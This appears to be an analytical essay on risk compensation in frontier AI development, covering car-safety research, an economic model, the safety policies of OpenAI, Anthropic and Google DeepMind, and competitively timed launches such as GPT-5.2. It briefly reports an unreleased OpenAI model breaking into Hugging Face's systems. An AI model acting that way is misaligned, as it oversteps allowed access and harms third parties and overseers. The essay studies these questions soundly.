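# Whether frontier AI developers' pace responds to society's defenses

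## What risk compensation requires of an AI developer

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protection has made an activity safer. The usual example is a driver who goes faster because she is wearing a seat belt. The extra speed offsets some, and perhaps all, of the safety the belt gave her. In theory, she can end up in more danger than she was in without the belt.

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI) see a similar problem there. A frontier developer is a company that trains and releases the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People outside these companies are building protections against possible harm from AI. Software makers fix security holes before anyone can use an AI model to exploit them. DNA suppliers screen orders for the makings of dangerous viruses. Health agencies watch for outbreaks, and the United States limits exports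 of the chips that train large models. If these protections make the developers bolder, part of the benefit disappears.

Risk compensation can happen only if AI developers hold back today because of dangers outside their own companies. Suppose a company would release its next model on the same day whether or not hospitals had patched their computers. Patching would then not make the company less cautious, and patients would get the whole benefit. The concern therefore depends on how companies actually make release decisions. Research on car safety is a useful place to start because economists have debated the same mechanism there for fifty years and found it hard to measure.

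### The evidence from cars

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the first federal safety rules for American cars, which dated from 1966 and required seat belts and other devices. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the rules. Peltzman used accident figures from 1947 to 1972 to project the death rate without them, and found that the actual rate was no lower. Pedestrians made up a larger share of the dead, and accidents that damaged only property became more common, according to a literature review by Vrolix (2006), *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*.

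In Peltzman's explanation, a driver wants both safety and what he called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and some recklessness. Without a seat belt, each extra mile per hour adds a certain amount to her chance of death. The belt reduces that added risk, so she rationally speeds up, just as people tend to buy more of a thing when its price falls. The theory doesn't determine how large this response will be. She may keep most of the new safety or trade it all for speed, and Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* that she could even choose less safety than she had at the start.

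Researchers have disagreed about the size of this effect ever since. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the mechanical effect of the devices. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) reran Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or none. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) concluded that belts save fewer lives than the US government had estimated, but found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks.

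*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) has the longest run of data on those laws, from 1983 to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted were associated with a 5 to 9 percent fall in deaths among people inside cars. If belted drivers had become more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but in the main estimates they did not. When populous states were given more weight, most estimates did show a rise in these deaths in states that had toughened an existing law. That rise may be a sign of compensation, but it depends on how the states are weighted.

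Most of these studies compare whole states or countries. Winston and colleagues objected that such comparisons confuse the effect of a safety device with the traits of the people who buy it, since careful drivers are more likely to choose a car with airbags and would crash less often anyway. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996, of whom 271 switched from a car without an airbag to a car with one. Once they accounted for differences between drivers, neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on accidents or injuries. They inferred that drivers had traded the added safety for quicker trips. That is a lot to conclude from 614 accidents with only property damage and 32 with a possible or evident injury. They also didn't measure how fast anyone drove, so they could estimate only the combined effect of better equipment and changed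 behavior.

In Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his 1975 study primitive and said he would ask an undergraduate to redo it. He also said his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the effect in particular cases, which is a fair description of the literature.

The term "risk compensation" is often also used for a stronger claim, which researchers call risk homeostasis. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behavior until the danger they feel matches it, so that in the long run safety devices achieve almost nothing. The usual example is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply while people were nervous, but accident rates returned to their previous level within a year. Vrolix reports that the theory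 remains controversial, partly because nobody has a good way to measure a target level of risk. The weaker claim, that people offset some of the added safety by taking more risks, has better support. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood nearer to a masked partner during the Covid-19 pandemic, but that risk compensation was at best partial.

### When people compensate

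The road studies make more sense if one considers which protections people respond to. In a lecture published in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the debate and described risk compensation as the idea that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. He proposed four conditions, which Vrolix lists as visibility, effect, motivation and control. Compensation is unlikely unless the protection is easy to notice, it affects how the car handles or how safe the driver feels, the driver has a reason to change his behavior, and he is free to change it. Vrolix adds that drivers generally have a good deal of freedom because police do not enforce most traffic laws rigorously.

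The conditions help explain why several researchers have found more compensation for antilock brakes than for airbags. A driver notices better brakes every time she stops, but she doesn't feel an airbag until a crash.

For an AI company, the counterpart of driving speed is its pace, meaning how soon it trains larger models, how soon it releases them, and how many people it releases them to. A company can be fast in one respect and slow in another, for instance by training a very capable model early and then letting only a few customers use it for months.

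Developer safeguards are protections that a company builds itself, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse), monitoring what models do, and testing them in isolated environments. Societal defenses are protections outside the company, such as software patching, DNA screening, disease surveillance and chip export controls. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates measures that change which AI systems exist and who can use them from measures that reduce the resulting harm, which it calls adaptation. Chip controls would not count as adaptation in that scheme, because they limit who can build powerful AI. For an American developer, though, they are still a protection that somebody else supplies.

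Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing harm while *holding fixed* which capabilities companies create and how far these spread. Risk compensation is the possibility that companies create or release more because society is better defended. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a well-defended society could use AI capabilities that serve both good and harmful ends, and could allow more open development, without accepting intolerable risk. On that view, a company that releases more because the world has become safer may be doing what the defenders hoped for. This becomes a problem when the defenders had counted on the whole reduction in harm and get only part of it, or when the company misjudges how much safer the world has become.

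Hedlund's conditions apply differently to a company than to a driver. A company has ample motivation to release earlier, since doing so brings in revenue and customers. Visibility is poorer, because a company can test in an afternoon whether its own classifier blocks a request but may need months to learn whether thousands of hospitals have installed a patch. Control varies, because laws, investors, a chip shortage or the company's own written rules may leave it little choice.

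The condition about effect is the hardest to judge. Better brakes protect the driver directly, but when a hospital patches its software, the AI company gains only indirectly, through a smaller chance of lawsuits, scandal or new regulation, or because its staff care what happens to the patients. In this respect, outside defenses are more like airbags than brakes, which gives some reason to expect developers to respond less strongly than drivers do.

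### A model with one developer

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out how strong the response could be for a single AI developer acting rationally. In his model the developer chooses a number *C*, which stands for how capable an AI system it deploys and how widely. Other people have already done an amount *S* of safety work. Deployment then ends in catastrophe, which is worth 0 to the developer, or in survival, which is worth *C* + *k*. The constant *k* is the value that the developer places on life without AI, measured against catastrophe. The developer maximizes

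expected utility = (chance of survival) × (*C* + *k*).

The chance of survival is 1 if the developer deploys nothing, falls as *C* rises, and rises with *S* for any *C* above zero. The formula e^(−*C*/*S*) has these properties and keeps the arithmetic simple.

Adding capability raises the prize at a proportional rate of 1/(*C* + *k*) and lowers the chance of winning it at a proportional rate of 1/*S*. The developer gains by adding capability until the two rates are equal, at *C* = *S* − *k*. If *S* is below *k*, it deploys nothing.

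If *k* equals 1 and other people double their safety work from 2 to 4, the developer raises *C* from 1 to 3. The additional safety work therefore increases the ratio *C*/*S* from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the chance of survival from 0.61 to 0.47. The table extends the calculation and adds a developer that cannot raise *C* above 1.

| Safety work by others (*S*) | *C*, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | *C*, ceiling of 1 | Survival, ceiling of 1 |
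|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.88 |

The developer with no ceiling chose correctly by its own standard. At *S* = 4, staying at *C* = 1 would have given it a 0.78 chance of survival but an expected utility of 1.56, compared with 1.89 at *C* = 3. Safety work in this model encourages more capability by making it less risky, much as the seat belt did with speed for Peltzman's drivers.

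The results are more encouraging in the columns with a ceiling. Money, computing power or pressure from rivals may determine how far a company can go, whatever it thinks of the danger. Between *S* = 2 and *S* = 4, such a company is already at its limit, so it cannot respond to additional safety work by going further, and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Below *S* = 2, the company has not reached the ceiling, and more safety work still lowers survival because it is what leads the developer to deploy at all.

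Trammell uses aviation as an example. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes, so making planes safer led to more crashes at first. Once flying was common, further improvements greatly reduced crashes per flight, since passengers would gain very little from a more reckless pilot. He expects compensation to be stronger in car racing, where a little more speed can win the race. For the same reason, it may be stronger among several competing developers than for the lone developer in his model.

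In the model, a company can offset outside defenses only if it sees or expects them before choosing its pace. Otherwise, the defenses provide their full benefit. Even a company that does react may take a long time to adjust, and people are safer during that delay.

A developer also acts on the protection it believes exists, which may differ from the actual level. If others have done 2 units of safety work but the developer believes they have done 4, it deploys *C* = 3, and the chance of survival is 0.22, compared with 0.61 if its belief were correct. An oversold defense can therefore be more dangerous than a modest one that everybody understands.

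Finally, it matters which systems the protection makes safer. Trammell advises people who worry about risk compensation to work on risks from systems that companies would have deployed anyway. Work that mostly makes a withheld system safer gives the company a reason to deploy it.

### How far the model applies

Trammell's *S* is safety work in general, and much of what he had in mind is work on the AI system itself. Counting patches or disease surveillance as *S* extends his model. This is reasonable where a defense lowers the chance of disaster at a given level of deployment. The model fits ordinary harms less well, because a wave of fraud or a cyberattack on a city does not end the world or put the developer out of business.

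A larger gap is that a developer may not bear the losses it causes, whereas Trammell's developer perishes along with everyone else. Suppose instead that an accident would leave the company exactly as well off as if it had never deployed anything, which amounts to setting *k* at 0 in the formula. The company then chooses *C* = *S*, and the chance of survival stays at 0.37 however much other people do. Their work is wholly offset, but it does not backfire. Now suppose that the company keeps all its gains even when other people suffer. It then has no reason to hold back and goes as far as its money and computing power allow. Outside defenses deliver their full benefit because the company does not take more risk in response, but the initial risk is much higher.

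Risk compensation requires restraint, meaning that a developer moves more slowly than it would if it had no safety worries. A reader who commented on Trammell's model did not see people holding back much over safety at the time. The reader thought they might never do so, because the world could go on at nearly full speed until it reached either triumph or disaster. In that case, safety work would reduce risk with little offset from developers speeding up. But the reader found it realistic that everybody might be restrained later, and that earlier safety work would then make them less worried.

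Trammell largely agreed. He said he had no firm view on whether compensation was a big problem for AI. He guessed that there was not much restraint yet, so the conditions for strong compensation were mostly not met. But he thought there was a good chance this would change. If companies could build systems that offered enormous benefits along with enormous risks, their safety worries would slow them much further below the pace they would otherwise choose, leaving more caution for better protection to undo. Neither of them cited figures on how companies behave. Their disagreement is about the future, and evidence from particular decisions could support either view.

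### How to read a particular decision

No one can run Trammell's experiment on a real company, doubling the world's defenses and watching what it does. What one can do is look at occasions when a developer sped up, slowed down or held a model back, and ask about each of them:

1. What did the company decide? Training a model, releasing it to everyone and releasing it to a few hundred organizations are separate decisions.
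2. What reason did it give, and did it give that reason before the decision or only afterwards?
3. In what state were the outside defenses against the particular danger? A better vaccine program says nothing about a model whose dangerous skill is hacking.
4. Did the decision come after a change in those defenses, or after the company had good reason to expect one?
5. What else could explain it? The company may have improved its own safeguards, a competitor may have launched something, a shortage of chips may have ended, or a government may have stepped in.

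Companies often cite capability thresholds and marginal risk in the reasons they give, and both are easy to mistake for evidence about outside defenses. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, named in a developer's policy, at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. A company that delays a model because it has crossed a threshold may be reacting only to what the model can do, without considering how well the world could cope. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. It depends on the outside world, but it can fall without anyone becoming safer, for example when a rival publishes an equally dangerous model.

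A company that holds back a model until defenders have had time to prepare also gives evidence that its pace depends on society's defenses, just as a company that speeds up once they are ready does. The delay shows restraint that the company could later relax, but only a later decision can show whether better defenses lead it to do so.

In the comparison of drivers by Winston and colleagues, careful people bought the airbags, so anyone who looked only at airbag owners would have wrongly concluded that airbags made drivers careful. Cautious AI companies may likewise be the ones that both fund outside defenses and hold models back, so finding the two together would not show that the defenses changed a company's pace in either direction.

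A company's stated reasons are evidence of its motives, but not proof. A company that is short of computing power has something to gain from calling a delay a safety measure. One that has already decided to launch can cite recent patches to reassure people, but it may have as much reason not to mention other people's defenses, since relying on them could look careless if something went wrong. A reason deserves more weight when the company committed to it in advance, when acting on it cost the company money, or when the decision changed as soon as the stated condition did.

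## What the developers' written safety policies tie their pace to

Developers' advance commitments are most likely to be in the rules they wrote before they had a particular model to launch. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, calls these rules frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one and traces the idea to METR's own work in 2023.

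Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) have each tied that promise partly to the outside world, though they did not have to. They have written a good deal about rivals into their policies and very little about patches, vaccines or DNA screening.

### What a dangerous ability triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical if it opens a route that has no real precedent. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training make a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it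 enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, though the board may reverse the decision.

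In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its model Astra as Critical for hacking. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI says the rewrite was only partly a response to the breach and was part of a wider tightening of standards as models grow more capable.

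OpenAI's public account of that period ties its pace to its own safeguards. In the summary of *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company wrote that "new safeguards are guiding the pace of model development". Under that heading it lists secure research environments, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning, and research on alignment, which means getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists similar measures, from isolated test environments to protections against misuse after release. Safeguards like these also slow a company simply by using computing power. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent.

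Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and automated AI research. Before Google DeepMind releases a model that has crossed one, an internal body must judge the remaining risk acceptable. A safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the company has reduced the severe risks enough, informs that judgment. These release conditions are narrower than OpenAI's rule for Critical models. When a model crosses the threshold for weapons or hacking, Google DeepMind can keep training it and using it internally if it adequately protects the model's parameters against theft.

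Anthropic has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and for automated research, but none for hacking. In February 2026, it changed the consequences of crossing a threshold a great deal.

### How Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety measures would keep the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped those measures into AI Safety Levels. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to move up to the required level or, if it could not, stop.

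Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the pledge. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July 2026, has a table that lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, alongside what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's plans for itself are close to the standard it recommends for the industry on the dangers it already handles. It expects to meet that standard continuously for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. The gap is wider for automated research. Anthropic thinks a developer at that stage should be able to argue that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that the developer's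 own chief executive could not bypass the controls. Its own plan for that stage consists of security research, full logs of AI development, tests of its models and safeguards, and published reports with outside review. It does not guarantee that this will be enough.

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, because the total risk from AI depends on what several developers do. If one of them stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

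Anthropic also gives a practical reason. It can't yet say in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a future threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed, and it came to regard fixed lists of controls as too rigid. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported in its log of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for automated research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and the judgment was more subjective than it would have liked.

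Critics replied that the older text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that it read as a promise to do so whatever others did. They argued that Anthropic could have made the promise conditional on its rivals' restraint if it had meant that. The critics have a good case about how to read the text, because Anthropic itself now describes the earlier commitment as made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

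The harder disagreement is over what a pause by one company would achieve. If rivals would continue at the same speed, the company that pauses loses customers and influence, and another company releases a similar model a little later. If rivals would also slow down, either because the leader had been setting the pace or because its example prompted regulators to act, then the old pledge had value that the new policy gives up. Anthropic's policy contains no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

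Anthropic's duty to wait now depends largely on competition. The duty applies only to models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its speed for reasons that probably include automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

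Anthropic has also promised to delay in a situation where it is not ahead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make a good case that the model is safe, Anthropic must match or exceed their precautions and delay until it does. If it learns only that one rival has adopted a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, it promises a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily a delay. If a careless rival is close behind, it has not promised to delay.

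Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which of these situations it is in. Both duties to delay begin only when it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so when it is unsure, neither requires it to delay. One secretive company could keep the second duty from ever taking effect. Neither duty is triggered by a model that is very good at biology or hacking but could not replace a research staff, although Anthropic has committed to keeping its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are now.

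In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. Under the current text, it is to "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even when it has no duty to do so. But an outsider can no longer predict from the policy when Anthropic will choose to pause.

### When a rival is careless

Developers usually measure their models against fixed baselines, so a competitor's release of a dangerous model does not change the thresholds. For help with weapons, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Competition comes in later, when a developer decides how strong its safeguards have to be.

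Under its written safety policy, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" after rigorously confirming that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. For example, if a rival's model will help anyone write working attack code, most of the people OpenAI's model turns away can go to the rival. OpenAI gives up as much as before by refusing them, but its refusals prevent fewer attacks. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

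Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause does cover Critical models, but it loosens the safeguards OpenAI requires without abolishing them. OpenAI must still have stronger safeguards than the rival, so if the rival had none, OpenAI would need only some, as long as it could still argue that overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

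Google DeepMind routinely compares its models with other developers' when it estimates risk. It says that if other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also lower the recommended security level for its own model's parameters if thieves can get an equivalent model elsewhere, because strong protection would then achieve little. Unlike OpenAI, it does not commit to telling the public when a competitor's model has changed a decision.

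Anthropic uses procedural requirements to guard against abuse of the argument that its own contribution to a risk is small. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and goes ahead partly because of that argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and precautions and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of continuing and report what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, approval must come from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that can order outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

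All these clauses work in the opposite direction from risk compensation, because a company that acted on one would move faster when the world was more dangerous. OpenAI, for example, may lower its requirements after an event that could "significantly increase the baseline risk of severe harm".

### Where society's defenses come in

No clause in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind lowers a requirement or raises a threshold because society's defenses have improved. Google DeepMind comes closest. For each dangerous ability, it recommends how well the whole industry should protect a model's parameters from theft, using a scale from the research institute RAND. For models that substantially help with serious cyberattacks, it recommends level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It grants that state hackers might also want such a model,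 but advises against stronger protection because of the harm to innovation and the potential for "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" after a theft. For models that manipulate people on a large scale, it cites "the viability of social defenses".

Google DeepMind's framework, which guides the company's decisions, gives other people's defenses as a reason to take fewer precautions. This is the reasoning behind risk compensation. But the company only expects those defenses, and the framework includes no test of whether they have appeared. As in Trammell's model, taking fewer precautions could backfire if the protection turned out weaker than expected.

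The clause deserves limited weight. It concerns theft, and affects the pace of development only because tighter security takes time and money. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for hacking and manipulation to level 2+. The level for weapons is 2+ too, even though Google DeepMind stresses how hard it is to build defenses against some of them. It justifies that level differently, arguing that the groups who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. It recommends a higher level only for automated AI research, partly because a stolen model could damage society's ability to adapt to powerful AI.

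OpenAI's rules for deciding which dangers to track give society's defenses a less direct way to affect its duties. A capability must meet five criteria, which OpenAI says Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly inspired. One is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to put it right. If a new defense made a slow-moving harm remediable, OpenAI could in principle stop tracking the capability, and the duties that come with tracking it would end. A defense against a sudden harm would not have this effect, because the harm would still be immediate.

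OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 for what sounds like a similar reason. It wrote that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. It did not claim that society had become better at resisting manipulation, so its decision was about who should handle the problem. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but thought that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He pointed out that the first version of the framework had covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

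OpenAI's definition of dangerous hacking could also let its pace respond to society's defenses. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which depends partly on how well hardened those systems are. If banks and power companies fixed their software thoroughly enough, the same model might no longer count as Critical, and OpenAI could release it under the lighter rules for High. This would not require a change to the policy, but OpenAI would have to test the model against up-to-date systems, and the owners of those systems would have to improve them faster than the models improve.

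Google DeepMind's thresholds could respond in a similar way, because they refer to additional expected harm, and good defenses reduce the harm expected from a given ability. When the company reviews a release, it may also consider how often people have tried to misuse comparable models and how severe the incidents were. Fewer or milder incidents can justify weaker safeguards. Successful patching or outbreak surveillance would tend to make incidents fewer or milder, although good luck could have the same effect.

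Regulation is the outside protection that Anthropic's policy most clearly takes into account. Its recommendations for the industry tie the strength of a developer's security to the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible governance regime". If an enforceable agreement covered a foreign state or a rival company, developers could weaken their security against it. Anthropic's rewrite of the policy probably also lets outside defenses affect its own decisions more than before. The earlier policy's test was whether the company had the required safeguards, so better vaccines could not change the result. Now Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk, taking into account any considerations it finds material. Better vaccines reduce that risk, so they could change the decision. However, the rewrite also removed much of the restraint that such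 defenses could have loosened.

OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that outside defenses matter. OpenAI describes new biological threats as Critical partly because there are "few available societal safeguards", and its guidelines for that threshold include contributing to pandemic preparedness. Anthropic commits to giving policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying biological threats. But neither has said how much those defenses would have to improve before it changed its own requirements.

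The table compares the three policies. Other developers on METR's list have their own, and Meta or xAI may have written something different.

| Policy | Capability | Own safeguards | Rivals' conduct | Societal defenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research. Only automated research can trigger a duty to delay. | Leaders decide whether benefits justify the risk that remains after safeguards. | Must delay if clearly ahead without a strong safety case, or if less careful than rivals that all have one. Otherwise free to choose. | No direct clause. They could affect the weighing of risks and benefits. |
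| OpenAI, version 2 | High and Critical thresholds for weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. | Must be sufficient before release at High, and during development at Critical. | May require less if a rival lacks comparable safeguards, but must stay more protective and say so publicly. | No direct clause. They could affect which harms count as irremediable and which systems a model can hack. |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Thresholds for weapons, hacking, manipulation and automated research. | An internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. Training can usually continue. | Similar, less protected models elsewhere reduce the estimated risk of a release. | Expected defenses count against stronger theft protection for hacking and manipulation. |

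## OpenAI's "code red" and other launches timed by rivals

The clauses about rivals in these policies concern how strong a developer's safeguards must be. They leave the launch date to executives, who must also consider competitors. In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2, about three weeks after Google launched a model stronger than any OpenAI then offered. People inside OpenAI told reporters enough about the release that their account can be compared with the company's.

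### From Gemini 3 to GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and added it to Search and other products the same day. OpenAI had released its newest model, GPT-5.1, six days earlier. In the last week of November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned staff in a memo of "rough vibes" ahead. On December 1, he declared a "code red" in another memo.

*Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) summarizes reporting on the memo by the news site The Information. Altman wrote that ChatGPT was at a critical time and that OpenAI would move resources to it from other projects. He also said the company would release a new reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before answering) the following week, and that the model beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January, after eight weeks.

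OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on Thursday, December 11. Going by the release dates 9to5Mac lists, that was 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5.

Accounts conflict on why OpenAI released GPT-5.2 when it did. The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch later in December but chose December 9 because of pressure from competitors, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the model was not a response to Gemini 3. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the code red "helps with the release" but was not why the model came out that week, and that OpenAI had been building it for many months. Business customers had also been testing it for several weeks, so OpenAI had finished it before Altman sent the memo, as Kahn (2025) points out in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*.

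Both accounts can be mostly true, because a company that can't build a frontier model in ten days can still decide in that time to launch one that is nearly ready. If The Verge was right about the original plan, OpenAI moved the launch up by three weeks at most, but the change may have been larger. The Information had reported that OpenAI was aiming to release a model code-named Garlic by early 2026. Kahn gives Garlic as the internal name for GPT-5.2, although BGR was not sure that the two were the same model.

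Some employees reportedly asked for a later release date so they could improve the model, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. Their request was about quality and doesn't establish that OpenAI skipped any safety work. Simo denied that the company had rushed. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that GPT-5.2 generally matched or outperformed GPT-5.1 at avoiding disallowed answers, with particular gains on suicide, mental health and emotional reliance. These are the company's own tests, they compare the model only with its predecessor, and they can't show what a few more weeks of testing would have found.

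OpenAI's executives explained the launch date by pointing to the model's readiness, while the insiders pointed to competition from Google. Neither group mentioned any improvement in society's defenses, which would have had little time to improve in three weeks. The episode is therefore good evidence that a rival can move a launch date by a few weeks, but it doesn't show whether better defenses would have moved it too.

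### What OpenAI put off

The code red also slowed parts of the company. Altman postponed advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) notes that OpenAI had been counting on several of these projects for revenue. The Wall Street Journal also listed the video app Sora 2 and work toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, among the projects slowed, according to Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*.

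OpenAI delayed its agents in December 2025 because of competition, not out of caution about the damage that agents can do and chatbots can't. It wanted the people and computing power for ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, described a code red as a way to concentrate effort on one topic, and said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared them before. Earlier ones responded to the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude.

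One postponement did involve protecting users. OpenAI had promised an "adult mode" for ChatGPT for December 2025 but now expected it in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) quotes no commercial reason for the delay. Simo said that the company was still working out how to identify teenagers without misclassifying adults. So OpenAI could hold back a feature over safety even during a code red, but it was waiting on its own age-estimation system, and delaying a feature is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a flagship model.

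### Testing before earlier launches

A developer shows restraint when it runs safety tests for longer than it commercially needs to. Reports from before the code red suggest that competition had already shortened safety testing.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, just ahead of Google's annual conference, as Palazzolo and Huang note in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’*. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. A Washington Post investigation, which the Sun Journal republished, found that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week to meet the launch date. Three people familiar with the matter said some of the safety team felt pressured to hurry. One said OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

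OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule was tight and that this was not the best way to work. The concession deserves more weight than the denial, because the company had nothing to gain from it. Testing by outsiders took longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, examined versions of the model from early March to late June, starting about two months before the launch and continuing after it.

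OpenAI's contingency plan is more revealing than the length of its tests. Executives had agreed in April that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a real safeguard because it gave OpenAI something safer to release, but it also meant that a bad result would change which model came out but not the launch date.

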